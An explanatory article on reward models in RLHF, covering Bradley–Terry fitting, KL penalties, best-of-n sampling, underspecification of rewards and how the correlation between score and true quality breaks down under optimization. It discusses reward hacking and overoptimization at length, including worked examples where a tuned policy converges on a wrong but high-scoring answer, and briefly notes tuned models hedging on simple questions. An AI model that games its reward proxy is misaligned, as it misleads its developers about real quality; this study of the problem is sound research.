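# Reward models as proxies for human values: underspecification and the loss of reliability as the tuned policy drifts from its reference model

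## What a reward model is and how a language model is tuned against it

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, meant to predict how well people would like that answer. Developers train it on many thousands of human comparisons, in which a person picks the better of two answers to the same prompt. They then adjust the language model so that its answers earn higher scores. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and it became widely known through OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in 2022.

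Developers use reward models because nobody can write down a formula for a helpful answer, but people can recognize one. Lambert (2025) writes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the method works partly because telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than producing a good one. Where a program can check the result, as in mathematics, developers now often train on the check itself. They use reward models for the rest, which is largely style and preferences that are hard to quantify.

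Developers want to improve the quality of the answers, called the true reward, but nobody can observe it directly. They use the reward model's score, called the proxy reward, in its place. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* (2022) describes the risk of doing this with an old maxim from economics: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." In RLHF, the risk arises because human comparisons leave open what the score should be on answers unlike the ones people compared, and tuning pushes the language model towards such answers.

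### The pipeline

A language model assigns a probability to every possible answer to a prompt. In reinforcement learning terms, it is a policy, a rule for selecting actions, where each action is a whole answer. Tuning usually starts from a model that developers have already trained on example answers to follow instructions. This starting model is the reference policy.

Developers sample several answers to each prompt and hire people to compare them. For InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, about 40 contractors ranked answers to some 33,000 prompts, four to nine answers at a time (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*). A ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairs. To build the reward model, developers usually copy a language model, add a small layer that turns its internal state at the end of the answer into one number, and train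 the resulting model on the pairs.

Developers then tune the policy. In each round, the policy answers a batch of prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and an optimization algorithm adjusts the policy's weights to make high-scoring answers more probable. Ouyang and colleagues ran this stage on 31,000 prompts without any human labels. Developers can also collect new comparisons on-policy, meaning on answers from the current policy, but most of the InstructGPT comparisons came from models that had not yet gone through this tuning.

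### Turning comparisons into scores

Fitting the reward model requires a rule that connects scores with choices. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. For two answers A and B to the same prompt, with scores r(A) and r(B),

P(A beats B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The logistic function σ turns any difference in scores into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two points gives 88%. Training then minimizes the loss

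−log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected)),

averaged over all the pairs. Say the current scores are 2.0 for A and 1.0 for B. If the labeller chose A, the loss is −log 0.73, or 0.31. If she chose B, it is −log 0.27, or 1.31, and the training step shrinks A's lead.

If 80 out of 100 labellers chose A, the average loss would be smallest at a lead of log 4, about 1.39 points, because the formula predicts 80% at that lead. The score therefore reflects how often people pick one answer over another, which is not quite the same as how much better the answer is. A trivial improvement that everybody notices produces a bigger lead than a large one that half the labellers miss. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that pairwise data can identify only differences in reward. Adding ten points to the score of every answer to a prompt does not change any predicted probability.

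### Measuring drift

Tuning without restraint would take the policy wherever the score is highest, sensible or not. Developers therefore measure how far the policy has moved and subtract a charge for it. Their measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. With π(y) for the probability that the tuned policy gives to an answer y, and π₀(y) for the reference policy's probability,

KL(π ‖ π₀) = Σ π(y) log [π(y) / π₀(y)],

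where the sum runs over all possible answers to the prompt. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat.

Suppose a prompt has only three possible answers, A, B and C, with reference probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and tuning changes these to 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. Answer A contributes 0.1 × log(1/6), or −0.18, to the drift. B contributes nothing because its probability has not changed. C contributes 0.6 × log 6, or 1.08. The sum, 0.90 nats, is the policy's drift from the reference model on this prompt.

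OpenAI also illustrates the unit with a sampling procedure. If answers are drawn from the reference policy until one falls in a chosen set, the KL divergence of that procedure is minus the natural logarithm of the set's probability. Ten nats therefore correspond to accepting about one answer in 22,000.

Real answers run to hundreds of tokens (words or pieces of words), so there are too many possible answers to sum over. Developers instead sample answers from the tuned policy and average log π(y) − log π₀(y), which for each answer is a sum over its tokens. Small shifts add up over a long answer, so a policy that shifts by 0.05 nats per token has moved by 10 nats if its answers are 200 tokens long. Lambert notes that the measure grows large when the tuned policy puts much probability on answers that were very unlikely before. Dropping old answers increases it much less. A policy that drops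 half of its former output, and keeps the other half in the same proportions, moves by only log 2, or 0.69 nats.

### The objective and its solution

The standard tuning objective is to maximize

E[r(y)] − β KL(π ‖ π₀),

where E[r(y)] is the average score of the policy's answers and β is a number that the developers choose. The subtracted term is the KL penalty, and a large β holds the policy close to its starting point. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, who tuned models to summarize Reddit posts, gave two reasons for it. The penalty deters the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of answer, and it keeps the answers from becoming too different from those in the reward model's training data. Lambert reports that most RLHF implementations still had a KL penalty in 2026.

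This objective has an exact solution, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, made the basis of a method that dispenses with the separate reward model:

π*(y) = π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z.

Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The best policy multiplies the reference probability of each answer by the exponential of its score divided by β, then rescales by Z. Suppose A, B and C from the example above have scores of 0, 1 and 2. At β = 1, their probabilities change from 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 to 0.28, 0.38 and 0.34, which raises the average score from 0.5 to 1.06 with a drift of 0.30 nats from the reference policy. At β = 0.5, they become 0.07, 0.27 and 0.66, with an average score of 1.59 and a drift of 1.06 nats. Practical algorithms aim for this optimum but only approximate it.

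The formula also shows that if the reward model overrates an answer by one point, the reweighting multiplies that answer's weight by exp(1/β), which is 2.7 at β = 1 and about 22,000 at β = 0.1. An undeserved point has the same effect as a deserved one. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) make a related objection to relying on the penalty. They argue that it does not correct the reward model's errors and that it anchors the policy to a model that generally did not produce the answers people compared. With enough tuning, the true reward can fall while the proxy reward keeps rising. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) set out to measure this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*.

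### Best-of-n

Best-of-n sampling also optimizes against a reward model, but without changing the language model's weights. It draws n answers from the reference policy and keeps the one with the highest score. Each answer the user sees takes n times as much computation to generate, but the method is simple and mathematically tractable, so many experiments on reward models use it.

Its drift follows from a short calculation. Rank all answers by score, and let u be the share of the reference policy's output that scores no higher than a given answer. All n draws fall at or below that rank with probability uⁿ, so best-of-n makes an answer at rank u about n·uⁿ⁻¹ times as likely as it was. The average logarithm of that ratio is

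log n − (n − 1)/n.

The KL divergence between best-of-n sampling and the reference model is 0.64 nats at n = 4 and 1.84 nats at n = 16. It grows only with the logarithm of n, so heavy optimization by this method is impractical. OpenAI's researchers typically reached around 10 nats with reinforcement learning on tasks such as summarization, which best-of-n sampling would need an n of about 60,000 to match.

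This formula is an upper bound on the KL divergence, as Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, though papers commonly present it as exact. The calculation above assumes that the same answer rarely appears twice among the n draws. If a prompt has only two possible answers, both equally likely, the KL divergence of best-of-n never exceeds log 2, even though the formula grows without limit as n increases.

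Beirami and colleagues also showed that the formula overshoots by at most 2n(n − 1) times the probability of the most likely answer. At n = 16, this maximum error is usually negligible for paragraph-length answers but may not be for one-word answers. At n = 60,000, the maximum is informative only if no answer has a probability above roughly one in several billion. Treating the formula as exact is therefore reasonable for long answers and modest n, and doubtful otherwise. OpenAI also found that when KL is small, best-of-n achieves more for the same KL than reinforcement learning does.

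### From human values to a score

Everything described so far acts on the score, which is several steps removed from human values. Given time and information, people could judge an answer by their values. A contractor gives a quick label instead, and a network learns to produce scores that fit the labels.

Even considered judgements express people's values imperfectly. Lambert stresses that preferences change over time and with the way a screen presents the options, and that a single number compresses many dimensions of quality. The judgements also reflect only some people's values. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that their procedure aligns a model to "the stated preferences of a specific group of people", mostly their labellers and themselves, rather than to human values in a broader sense.

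Much more can be lost between a considered judgement and a label. The InstructGPT contractors were mostly English speakers in the United States or Southeast Asia, they worked from OpenAI's written instructions, and they could not see the setting in which an answer would appear. To save money, most comparisons were labelled by only one person each, although labellers agreed with one another only about 73% of the time. Labellers were also told to favour humility about what one knows, which Ouyang and colleagues suspect is partly why the tuned models hedged on simple questions. Close supervision helps. Stiennon and colleagues trained their labellers, answered questions in a shared chat room and reached 77% agreement between labellers and researchers. The researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time, so the labels were about as good as the researchers' own judgement.

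The last step, fitting a score to the labels, adds further distortions. Stiennon and colleagues asked people to improve summaries with minimal edits, then checked whether their reward models scored the improved versions higher. When the edit had shortened the summary, other people preferred the improved version 76.4% of the time, but the larger reward model scored it higher only 62.6% of the time. The model favoured longer summaries more than people did.

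### Noise, misspecification and underspecification

These losses involve three faults that need different remedies. One is noise, which is random error in the labels, as when a tired contractor clicks the wrong answer. Noise largely averages out as labels accumulate.

A model is misspecified when no setting of its parameters can represent the truth. For example, if three equal groups of labellers rank three answers A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, then two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. No set of scores can reproduce this cycle. The best Bradley–Terry fit gives all three answers the same score and predicts 50% for every pair, however many labels one collects.

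Underspecification is the opposite problem, in which too many reward models fit the data well rather than none. Eisenstein and colleagues use the word for reward models that perform alike on data resembling their training data but diverge on other data. An example from Liu and colleagues shows how this can arise. Someone asked several chatbots who the president of South Africa was. One answered only "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa, added that political positions can change, and advised checking the latest sources. The person preferred the second answer. A score that tracks accuracy, length or caution would fit this label. Ten thousand more comparisons in which the accurate answer is also the long and cautious one would not distinguish between these scores. Comparisons in which the answers have only some of these qualities could distinguish them, but a policy being tuned may well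 start producing such answers before anyone has labelled any.

### What reliability can mean

Researchers can mean several things when they call a reward model reliable. The most common is pairwise accuracy, the share of comparisons in which the model gives the higher score to the answer people preferred. A natural baseline for this is how often people agree with each other. Stiennon and colleagues tested their larger reward model on news summaries, a kind of text they had not trained it on. It agreed with labellers 66.5% of the time, while labellers agreed with one another 66.9% of the time.

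However, accuracy depends on which answers are being compared. The same researchers tested ROUGE, an older automatic measure based on overlap with a reference text. It agreed with labellers on about 57% of pairs when the summaries came from models without RLHF, but on only about 50%, which is chance level, when they came from a model tuned on human feedback.

Correlation, a related measure, is the extent to which higher scores go with higher human ratings across many answers. Calibration is more demanding because it depends on how far apart two scores are, as well as which is higher. If a reward model is calibrated, people choose the higher-scoring answer 73% of the time among pairs whose scores differ by one point. Multiplying every score by ten would leave accuracy and correlation unchanged but ruin calibration. It would also make tuning at the same β far more aggressive, because the optimum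 depends on r(y)/β.

The gap between predicted and real improvement is closest to what a developer cares about. If the reward model scores each of the tuned policy's answers three points above the reference policy's, the Bradley–Terry model predicts that people will prefer the tuned policy's answers 95% of the time. If people prefer them only 60% of the time, most of the apparent gain is an artefact of the score. Measuring this gap requires new human comparisons of the tuned policy's answers. Gao and colleagues write that the expense of collecting such data is why researchers had often seen the effect but not carefully measured it.

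## Theory: what human comparisons leave undetermined

Human comparisons are expensive, so developers never have as many as they would like. But even unlimited comparisons would only partly determine a reward model, because different reward functions can predict exactly the same choices. This ambiguity is harmless between functions that would produce the same policy when used to tune a language model, but others would produce very different policies.

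### A constant for every prompt

The Bradley–Terry model depends only on differences in score, so comparisons cannot be used to detect a constant added to the scores of all answers to a prompt. This constant can differ between prompts. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, calls the zero level of a reward model arbitrary for each prompt.

The constant also cancels out in tuning. Adding c to every score multiplies each answer's weight in the optimal policy, and so the total Z, by exp(c/β), which leaves the probabilities unchanged. Scores of 10, 11 and 12 lead to the same policy as scores of 0, 1 and 2. *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026) gives the matching result for direct preference optimization, which can recover the true reward only up to an added amount that depends on the prompt.

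The constant does prevent meaningful comparisons of scores across prompts. A score of 7 for a poem and 4 for an explanation of tax law does not mean that the poem is better. Liu and colleagues note that practitioners either set the zero point by convention or use the scores only for rankings and differences.

### Sorting ambiguities by their consequences

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, gave a general method for telling harmless ambiguity from harmful. They treat a source of data as a function f, which takes the true reward function R and returns the data that people would produce under it, in unlimited quantity. If f(R₁) = f(R₂), no amount of such data can distinguish R₁ from R₂, and a learning algorithm may settle on either. They treat the intended use as another function, g, which takes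 a reward function and returns, for example, the best policy. The data are sufficient for that use if

f(R₁) = f(R₂) implies g(R₁) = g(R₂).

If people choose as the Bradley–Terry model says and compare every possible pair of answers to a prompt, their choices determine the reward function for that prompt up to an additive constant. Adding a constant doesn't change the best policy under a KL penalty, so the comparisons are sufficient for tuning.

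This result depends on people making mistakes. If labellers always chose the answer with the higher reward, their choices would reveal only the order of the rewards, not the distances between them. Rewards of 0, 1 and 2 would produce the same labels as rewards of 0, 1 and 100. Under the Bradley–Terry model, by contrast, a 73% majority indicates that the preferred answer's reward is one point higher. Skalse and colleagues therefore find noisy comparisons more informative than perfect ones, but they caution that this relies heavily on the exact form of the noise.

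*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which the distances between rewards matter. An agent can play safe for a reward of 0 or take a gamble that yields 11 or −10 with equal probability. The gamble averages 0.5, so the agent should take it. If winning yields 9 instead of 11, the gamble averages −0.5 and the agent should play safe. Error-free comparisons of the outcomes are the same in both cases, because people rank winning above safety and safety above losing. Tuning with a KL penalty also needs the distances, because it weighs each gain in score against drift from the reference model.

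Even noisy choices show how far apart two answers' scores are only if the developer knows how noisy the choices are. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) considers a reward model that estimates a mean score and a spread for each answer. Doubling all the means and spreads leaves every predicted preference unchanged, so comparisons cannot determine the scale. The paper proposes adding judgements of single answers against two fixed thresholds, which is enough to determine both the means and the spreads.

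### Answers that nobody compared

The assumption that people compare every pair is far from true for a language model, because a prompt has too many possible answers to list and labellers see only a handful. In *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) prove a guarantee limited to the pairs that occur in the data: if some set of Bradley–Terry scores can reproduce people's choices, the best fit reproduces them on those pairs.

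Some score differences can remain undetermined even among answers that people did compare. If labellers compare A with B and C with D, but never across the two pairs, adding five points to both C and D doesn't change the predicted preference within either pair. Reward models score answers from features of the text, so a comparison between two poems carries some information about other poems. Even so, *ResponseRank* (2025) points out that the scores of two answers are meaningfully comparable only if similar training comparisons connect them.

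A small example shows how this can change the tuned policy. Suppose a factual question has three possible answers:

- A is wrong and 50 words long.
- B is right and 100 words long.
- C is wrong and 250 words long.

The reference policy produces A, B and C with probabilities 50%, 49% and 1%. With four to nine samples per prompt, as in the InstructGPT data, C will usually be missing, so suppose labellers have compared only A and B. They chose B 88% of the time, which corresponds to a two-point lead for B.

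One reward function that fits these data gives two points for a right answer and ignores length. Another gives two points for every 50 words beyond the first 50 and ignores accuracy. Both put B two points ahead of A, and both would fit a million further comparisons of A and B equally well. They differ on C, which scores 0 for accuracy and 8 for length. The optimal policies follow from the formula:

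| Answer | Reference policy | Accuracy reward, β = 4 | Length reward, β = 4 | Accuracy reward, β = 1 | Length reward, β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (wrong, 50 words) | 50% | 38% | 36% | 12% | 1% |
| B (right, 100 words) | 49% | 61% | 58% | 88% | 11% |
| C (wrong, 250 words) | 1% | 1% | 5% | 0.2% | 88% |

Under a strong KL penalty (β = 4), the policies tuned with the accuracy reward and the length reward are nearly the same, and both are right more often than the reference policy. Under a weak penalty (β = 1), the accuracy-reward policy is right 88% of the time, while the length-reward policy is wrong 89% of the time.

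Pukdee and colleagues propose a measure, called connectivity, of how exposed a dataset is to this problem. For any two reward functions that the network could represent, they divide how much the functions' predicted gaps differ on the pairs in the data by how much the functions differ on the answers one cares about. Connectivity is the lowest value this ratio can take. It is zero if two functions agree on all the data and disagree elsewhere, as the accuracy and length rewards do. They prove a bound on the error of the learned scores that is inversely proportional to connectivity.

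Pukdee and colleagues also computed connectivity for four real preference datasets. They trained a simple reward model on 10,000 pairs from each and tested all four models on UltraFeedback, a general-purpose dataset. Two datasets that emphasize safety, HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF, had low connectivity to the test data (3.3 and 0.9, in units of 10⁻⁴), and their models reached 74.0% and 74.8% accuracy. SHP, which comes from Reddit discussions, had a connectivity of 15.1, and its model reached 78.4%. UltraFeedback's own training data did best at 82.2%, despite a connectivity of only 9.0, which they attribute to larger gaps between the scores. The comparison covers only four datasets, the safety dataset with lower connectivity had slightly higher accuracy, and the test labels came from another reward model rather than from people. The results suggest that coverage matters, but not that connectivity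 alone predicts accuracy.

### How people are assumed to choose

So far, we have assumed that people choose according to the Bradley–Terry model, in which only the reward of each option influences the choice. Knox and colleagues questioned this for tasks with many steps, such as driving, in which people compare short clips of behaviour. Developers usually assume that people prefer the clip with the higher total reward. In one of the paper's examples, the first clip shows a car speeding towards a brick wall it has not yet hit, and the second shows a car escaping a crash with a scrape. The first clip has the higher total reward because the scrape reduces the second clip's total, while the coming crash has not yet reduced the first's. Knox and colleagues suspect that most people would prefer the second clip. They propose that people judge by regret, meaning how far the decisions in a clip fall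 short of the best available ones.

The assumption about how people compare clips affects what can be learned from their comparisons. Knox and colleagues proved that unlimited comparisons based on regret always determine a reward function with the right optimal policies, and that unlimited comparisons based on total reward sometimes do not. Suppose an agent loses one point for every step it takes to reach a goal. Adding two points to every step does not change which of two equally long clips has the higher total reward, but the agent now gains a point per step, so its best policy is never to reach the goal.

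In standard RLHF a whole answer counts as one step, so a constant added to every score is harmless because the policy receives it only once per answer. The constant would matter if a developer added up the scores of all the replies in a conversation. An extra point per reply would then reward the policy for prolonging the conversation, and no comparison between single replies would show whether that point should be there.

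Assuming that people judge by regret is also demanding, because it requires them to recognize the best decision. Knox and colleagues concede that this is less likely when labellers lack expertise. In their experiment, people compared clips from a simple delivery game on a grid. The regret model predicted their choices better than the total-reward model did and led to better policies, but judging routes on a grid is much easier than judging legal advice.

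No simple model of choice is likely to be exactly right. Skalse and Abate (2024) argue in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that the relation between preferences and behaviour is too complex for any realistic model to capture in full, so researchers who infer people's goals from their actions need to know how much error a method can tolerate. Pukdee and colleagues show that fitted Bradley–Terry scores converge to the closest approximation the model allows. In their simulation, raising the number of comparisons from 128 to about 131,000 cut the average error in predicted preferences from 6.9 to 2.8 percentage points when the model's assumptions held, but only from 10.2 to 6.6 points when they did not.

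### Annotators who differ

People also disagree because they want different things. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use the term "hidden context" for anything that influences a label but is missing from the reward model's input, such as who the labeller was or which instructions they followed. They ask what a single score per answer represents when labels depend on hidden context.

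Given unlimited data and the freedom to assign each answer any score, a reward model fitted to human comparisons provably ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each answer by its average chance of winning against the others. At the best fit, no change to an answer's score can reduce the loss, which requires the answer's average predicted win rate to equal its actual one. A higher score always means a higher predicted win rate, so the scores and the win rates put the answers in the same order.

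An example from the paper shows that Borda count can differ from average welfare. Option A has a value of 10 for 60% of people and 0 for the rest. Option B has a value of 3 for 90% of people and 1 for the other 10%, all of whom get nothing from A. Option C has a value of 2 for everyone.

| Option | Average value | Win rate against the other two |
|---|---|---|
| A | 6.0 | (60% + 60%) / 2 = 60% |
| B | 2.8 | (40% + 90%) / 2 = 65% |
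| C | 2.0 | (40% + 10%) / 2 = 25% |

A has more than twice the average value of B, and a majority prefers A to each of the others. Yet B has the highest win rate, because almost everyone prefers B to C. The best-fitting Bradley–Terry scores put B about 0.15 points above A and so predict that 54% of people would choose B over A, when 40% do. A policy tuned on these scores would become more likely to produce B relative to A.

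If labellers had never seen C, A would score higher than B, so the ranking depends on which answers were compared. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that language models tend to produce many near-copies of the same answer, and that the number of copies reflects the sampling process as much as anyone's preferences. They describe a correction that gives less weight to answers that closely resemble many others, but a developer who uses it must first decide which answers count as similar.

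Some defend Borda count because it favours answers that nearly everybody finds acceptable, and Siththaranjan and colleagues themselves warn that catering to the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. They also prove that Borda count ranks options by average value when disagreement is just random variation that is the same for every option. It goes wrong when a minority has much more at stake than the majority. In their example, high-income users of a college admissions chatbot slightly prefer not to read about grants for poor students. They outnumber the low-income users who depend on that information, so the chatbot learns to leave it out.

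The labels do not contain the missing information, so a better method of fitting the reward model would not solve this problem. Suppose option A is worth 0 to everyone. If B is worth 3 to half the population and −1 to the other half, B is better on average. If B is worth 1 to one half and −3 to the other, A is better. In both cases, half the labellers choose B, so the two populations produce identical data and any algorithm must give the wrong answer for one of them. Halpern and colleagues report that asking each labeller for two comparisons rather than one can resolve the ambiguity under fairly mild conditions, if the data show which comparisons came from the same person.

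Siththaranjan and colleagues also tested the effect of hidden context on a real reward model. They trained it on a mixture of labels, some favouring the more helpful answer and some the more harmless one, without recording which criterion each label used. They then tested it on 187 pairs, each with a safe answer and a harmful one that a manipulative prompt had drawn from a chatbot. The model scored the harmful answer higher in 25.1% of pairs, compared with 3.7% for a model trained only on harmlessness labels. A variant that estimates a range of scores for each answer, and judges by the low end of the range, reduced the rate to 13.4%. The researchers had relabelled half of the data with GPT-3.5 to keep the labelling criterion hidden, so the effect may differ in size in ordinary preference data.

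### What decides where the data do not

Training returns a single reward function even if several fit the human comparisons equally well. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues studied this problem across machine learning in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020). They call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many predictors that do equally well on held-out test data from the same source as the training data. These predictors can behave very differently on data from other sources.

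D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from a structural conflict between the training data and the task. In one such conflict they cite, a system for diagnosing skin cancer relied on the ink marks that doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. The marks helped predict the diagnosis in the training data, so any accurate predictor would have used them. Retraining would have produced the same defect, whereas with underspecification it can produce a different one. The researchers therefore varied details that do not affect held-out performance, such as the random seed that sets a network's initial weights, and compared the resulting predictors on specially designed tests. The predictors diverged in every application they examined, including medical imaging, language processing and predictions from health records. Jacob Eisenstein, a co-author, later worked on the same problem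 in reward models.

The example of the three answers shows how the initial weights can determine which reward the model learns. Suppose the reward model has two weights, one for accuracy and one for each extra 50 words. B beats A by one unit on both, so the data fix the sum of the weights at 2 but not the difference between them. Training lowers the loss in small steps, and here each step changes both weights by the same amount, so their difference stays at its initial value. If both weights start at 0, they end at 1 and 1. If they start at 1 and −1, they end at 2 and 0, which is the accuracy reward. If they start at −1 and 1, they end at 0 and 2, which is the length reward. Further comparisons of A and B could not distinguish these three results.

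The model's design similarly affects how many points it learns to give each feature. If it measures length in units of 100 words instead of 50, training from zero gives 1.6 points for accuracy and only 0.4 for 50 extra words. In a real reward model, the features come from a pretrained language model, and training tends to attribute people's choices mostly to the features that vary most between answers.

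A reward model's architecture can even make it contradict the data. Halpern and colleagues describe a theorem about reward models that compute a weighted sum of fixed features. For some populations, the fitted model ranks two answers the wrong way round although every annotator prefers the same one, because one set of weights has to fit all the comparisons. This is misspecification rather than underspecification. A more flexible network can remove it, but the added flexibility also increases the number of functions that fit the data.

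### When the ambiguity does no harm

Arguably, developers do not need the true reward function, only one that leads to the right behaviour. Skalse and colleagues agree that identifying the reward uniquely is often unnecessary. They find that most kinds of data are good enough for finding the best policy, as long as the environment stays fixed and people choose as the model assumes. D'Amour and colleagues add that favouring predictors that rely on the right features need not reduce held-out performance, because the predictors that fit the data may include one that does.

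The reply is weaker when a reward model is used in conditions unlike those it was trained in. Skalse and colleagues note that if an agent can reach very different situations in the new environment, there are no guarantees, and the learned reward depends mostly on the learning algorithm's built-in tendencies. Tuning a language model creates a similar difficulty even if the prompts stay the same, because the model's answers change.

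In the example, the ambiguity does little harm at β = 4, where the policy still gives mostly A and B. At β = 1, whether the policy is usually right or usually wrong depends on which reward it is tuned on. Comparing B with C would quickly resolve the ambiguity, since the accuracy reward predicts that 88% of people would choose B and the length reward predicts that almost nobody would. But the reference policy produces C only once in a hundred answers, so a developer may have no reason to ask for that comparison until tuning has made C common.

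## Theory: why the correlation between score and human judgement falls under optimization

Like pairwise accuracy, the correlation between scores and human ratings depends on the answers used to measure it. Developers usually measure it on answers from the reference policy or similar models. Tuning then makes some of these answers common and others rare, so the correlation can change even if the reward model and people's opinions stay the same.

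Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, build this into their definition of reward hacking. They count a reward function as a proxy only if it correlates positively with the true reward on the behaviour of some base policy, which excludes functions that were never useful, such as the true reward with its sign reversed. In a traffic simulator, for example, average speed is a reasonable proxy for short commutes as long as cars behave much as human drivers do. Reward hacking occurs if optimizing the proxy leaves the true reward lower than it was under the base policy. They optimized proxies in this simulator, in simulations of pandemic policy and blood glucose control, and in RLHF. In all four settings, the correlation was positive under the base policy and broke down under optimization, and the true reward ended below its starting value.

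### An example with three answers

Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, gives an example in which a prompt has three possible answers, one good, one fair and one bad. The score is 60% true quality and 40% a spurious feature, which people's comparisons happened to reward although it does not make an answer better.

| Answer | Reference probability | True quality | Spurious feature | Score |
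|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 49% | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.62 |
| Fair | 49% | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.48 |
| Bad | 2% | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.64 |

The bad answer has the highest score, but it is so rare that score and quality still have a correlation of 0.88 across the reference policy's output. Gans shows that as the KL penalty shrinks towards zero, the policy converges on the bad answer. Reweighting the reference probabilities by exp(score/β), as the optimal policy does, shows what happens on the way:

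| β | Good | Fair | Bad | KL (nats) | Average score | Average quality | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 49% | 49% | 2% | 0 | 0.55 | 0.74 | 0.88 |
| 0.1 | 77% | 19% | 4% | 0.20 | 0.59 | 0.82 | 0.70 |
| 0.05 | 89% | 5% | 5% | 0.47 | 0.61 | 0.86 | 0.35 |
| 0.02 | 90% | 0.1% | 10% | 0.70 | 0.62 | 0.85 | −0.80 |
| 0.005 | 31% | 0% | 69% | 2.30 | 0.63 | 0.55 | −1.00 |

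The correlation falls well before quality does. By β = 0.05, it has dropped from 0.88 to 0.35, while average quality has risen from 0.74 to 0.86. The correlation was high at first because the score ranked good answers above fair ones. Tuning makes fair answers rare, so most of the remaining comparisons are between the good answer and the bad one, which the score ranks in the wrong order.

An exact relation connects the two columns. As the penalty weakens, average quality changes at the rate

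d E[quality] / d(1/β) = Cov(quality, score),

where the covariance is taken over the current policy's answers. A covariance is a correlation multiplied by both standard deviations, so the two have the same sign. Quality therefore rises as long as the correlation on the policy's own answers is positive, and it peaks when that correlation reaches zero. Here this happens at a β of about 0.035 and a drift of 0.6 nats.

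A negative correlation means further tuning will do harm, but the policy may still be much better than the reference policy. At β = 0.02 the correlation is −0.80, yet 90% of the answers are good. Average quality falls below the reference policy's only when β drops to about 0.008, at a drift of 1.1 nats.

Pairwise accuracy can fall slightly below chance while quality is still rising. If we draw two different answers from the reference policy, the score ranks them correctly 92% of the time, but at β = 0.05 this falls to 48%. Quality can still rise because accuracy counts every pair equally, whereas the covariance gives more weight to pairs with large gaps. The good answer scores 0.14 above the fair one, but the bad answer scores only 0.02 above the good one, so loosening the penalty slightly still removes more fair answers than it adds bad ones.

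*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) reports a milder decline in simulated environments such as road traffic. The proxy and true rewards were less correlated for trained agents than for agents early in training, but the correlation generally stayed high and was negative in only one of the four environments. Reward hacking also occurred where the correlation was positive. This is consistent with the covariance rule, which applies to policies that exactly reweight a reference policy. Ordinary training may not produce such policies, and a correlation across 30 runs of one agent does not show how that agent compares with an earlier one.

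### When drift does no harm

Now suppose that the scores and true rewards of the reference policy's answers are jointly Gaussian. Both follow a bell curve, and the average true reward rises in a straight line with the score. Reweighting by exp(score/β) then shifts both averages and leaves everything else as it was, including the correlation. If ρ is the correlation and σ_S and σ_R are the standard deviations of the score and the true reward,

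gain in score = σ_S² / β,

gain in true reward = ρ σ_S σ_R / β,

KL = σ_S² / (2β²).

Combining the last two gives

gain in true reward = ρ σ_R √(2 KL).

With a correlation of 0.6, standard deviations of 1 and a drift of 8 nats, the score gains 4 points and the true reward gains 2.4. This gap widens with drift, but more tuning always increases the true reward. In the three-answer example, by contrast, any drift beyond 0.6 nats did harm.

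The amount of drift therefore does not determine how much damage optimization does. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) makes this point for optimization methods in general. A method that moves a policy far from its starting point may take it to answers that the evaluator still judges accurately, while a small change can concentrate probability on a nearby error. Gao and colleagues likewise note that some changes to a policy increase the KL divergence without affecting either reward.

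To see why the two examples differ, fit a straight line that predicts the true reward from the score across the reference policy's answers. Each answer's true reward is the line's prediction plus a remainder. Under the reference policy, the remainders average zero and do not correlate with the score. After tuning,

gain in true reward = slope × gain in score + average remainder.

In the Gaussian case the remainders are independent of the score, so they still average zero after tuning. In the three-answer example, the line predicts a quality of 0.91 for the bad answer, but its actual quality is 0.4, which leaves a remainder of −0.51. This remainder barely lowers the correlation when the bad answer makes up 2% of the output, but it outweighs everything the score gets right when that share is 69%.

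The correlation under the reference policy determines how large the proxy's errors typically are, but not which answers have the large errors. Many different true rewards are therefore compatible with the same proxy and the same correlation. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) therefore trains policies against all reward functions that correlate sufficiently with the proxy, instead of relying on a single one.

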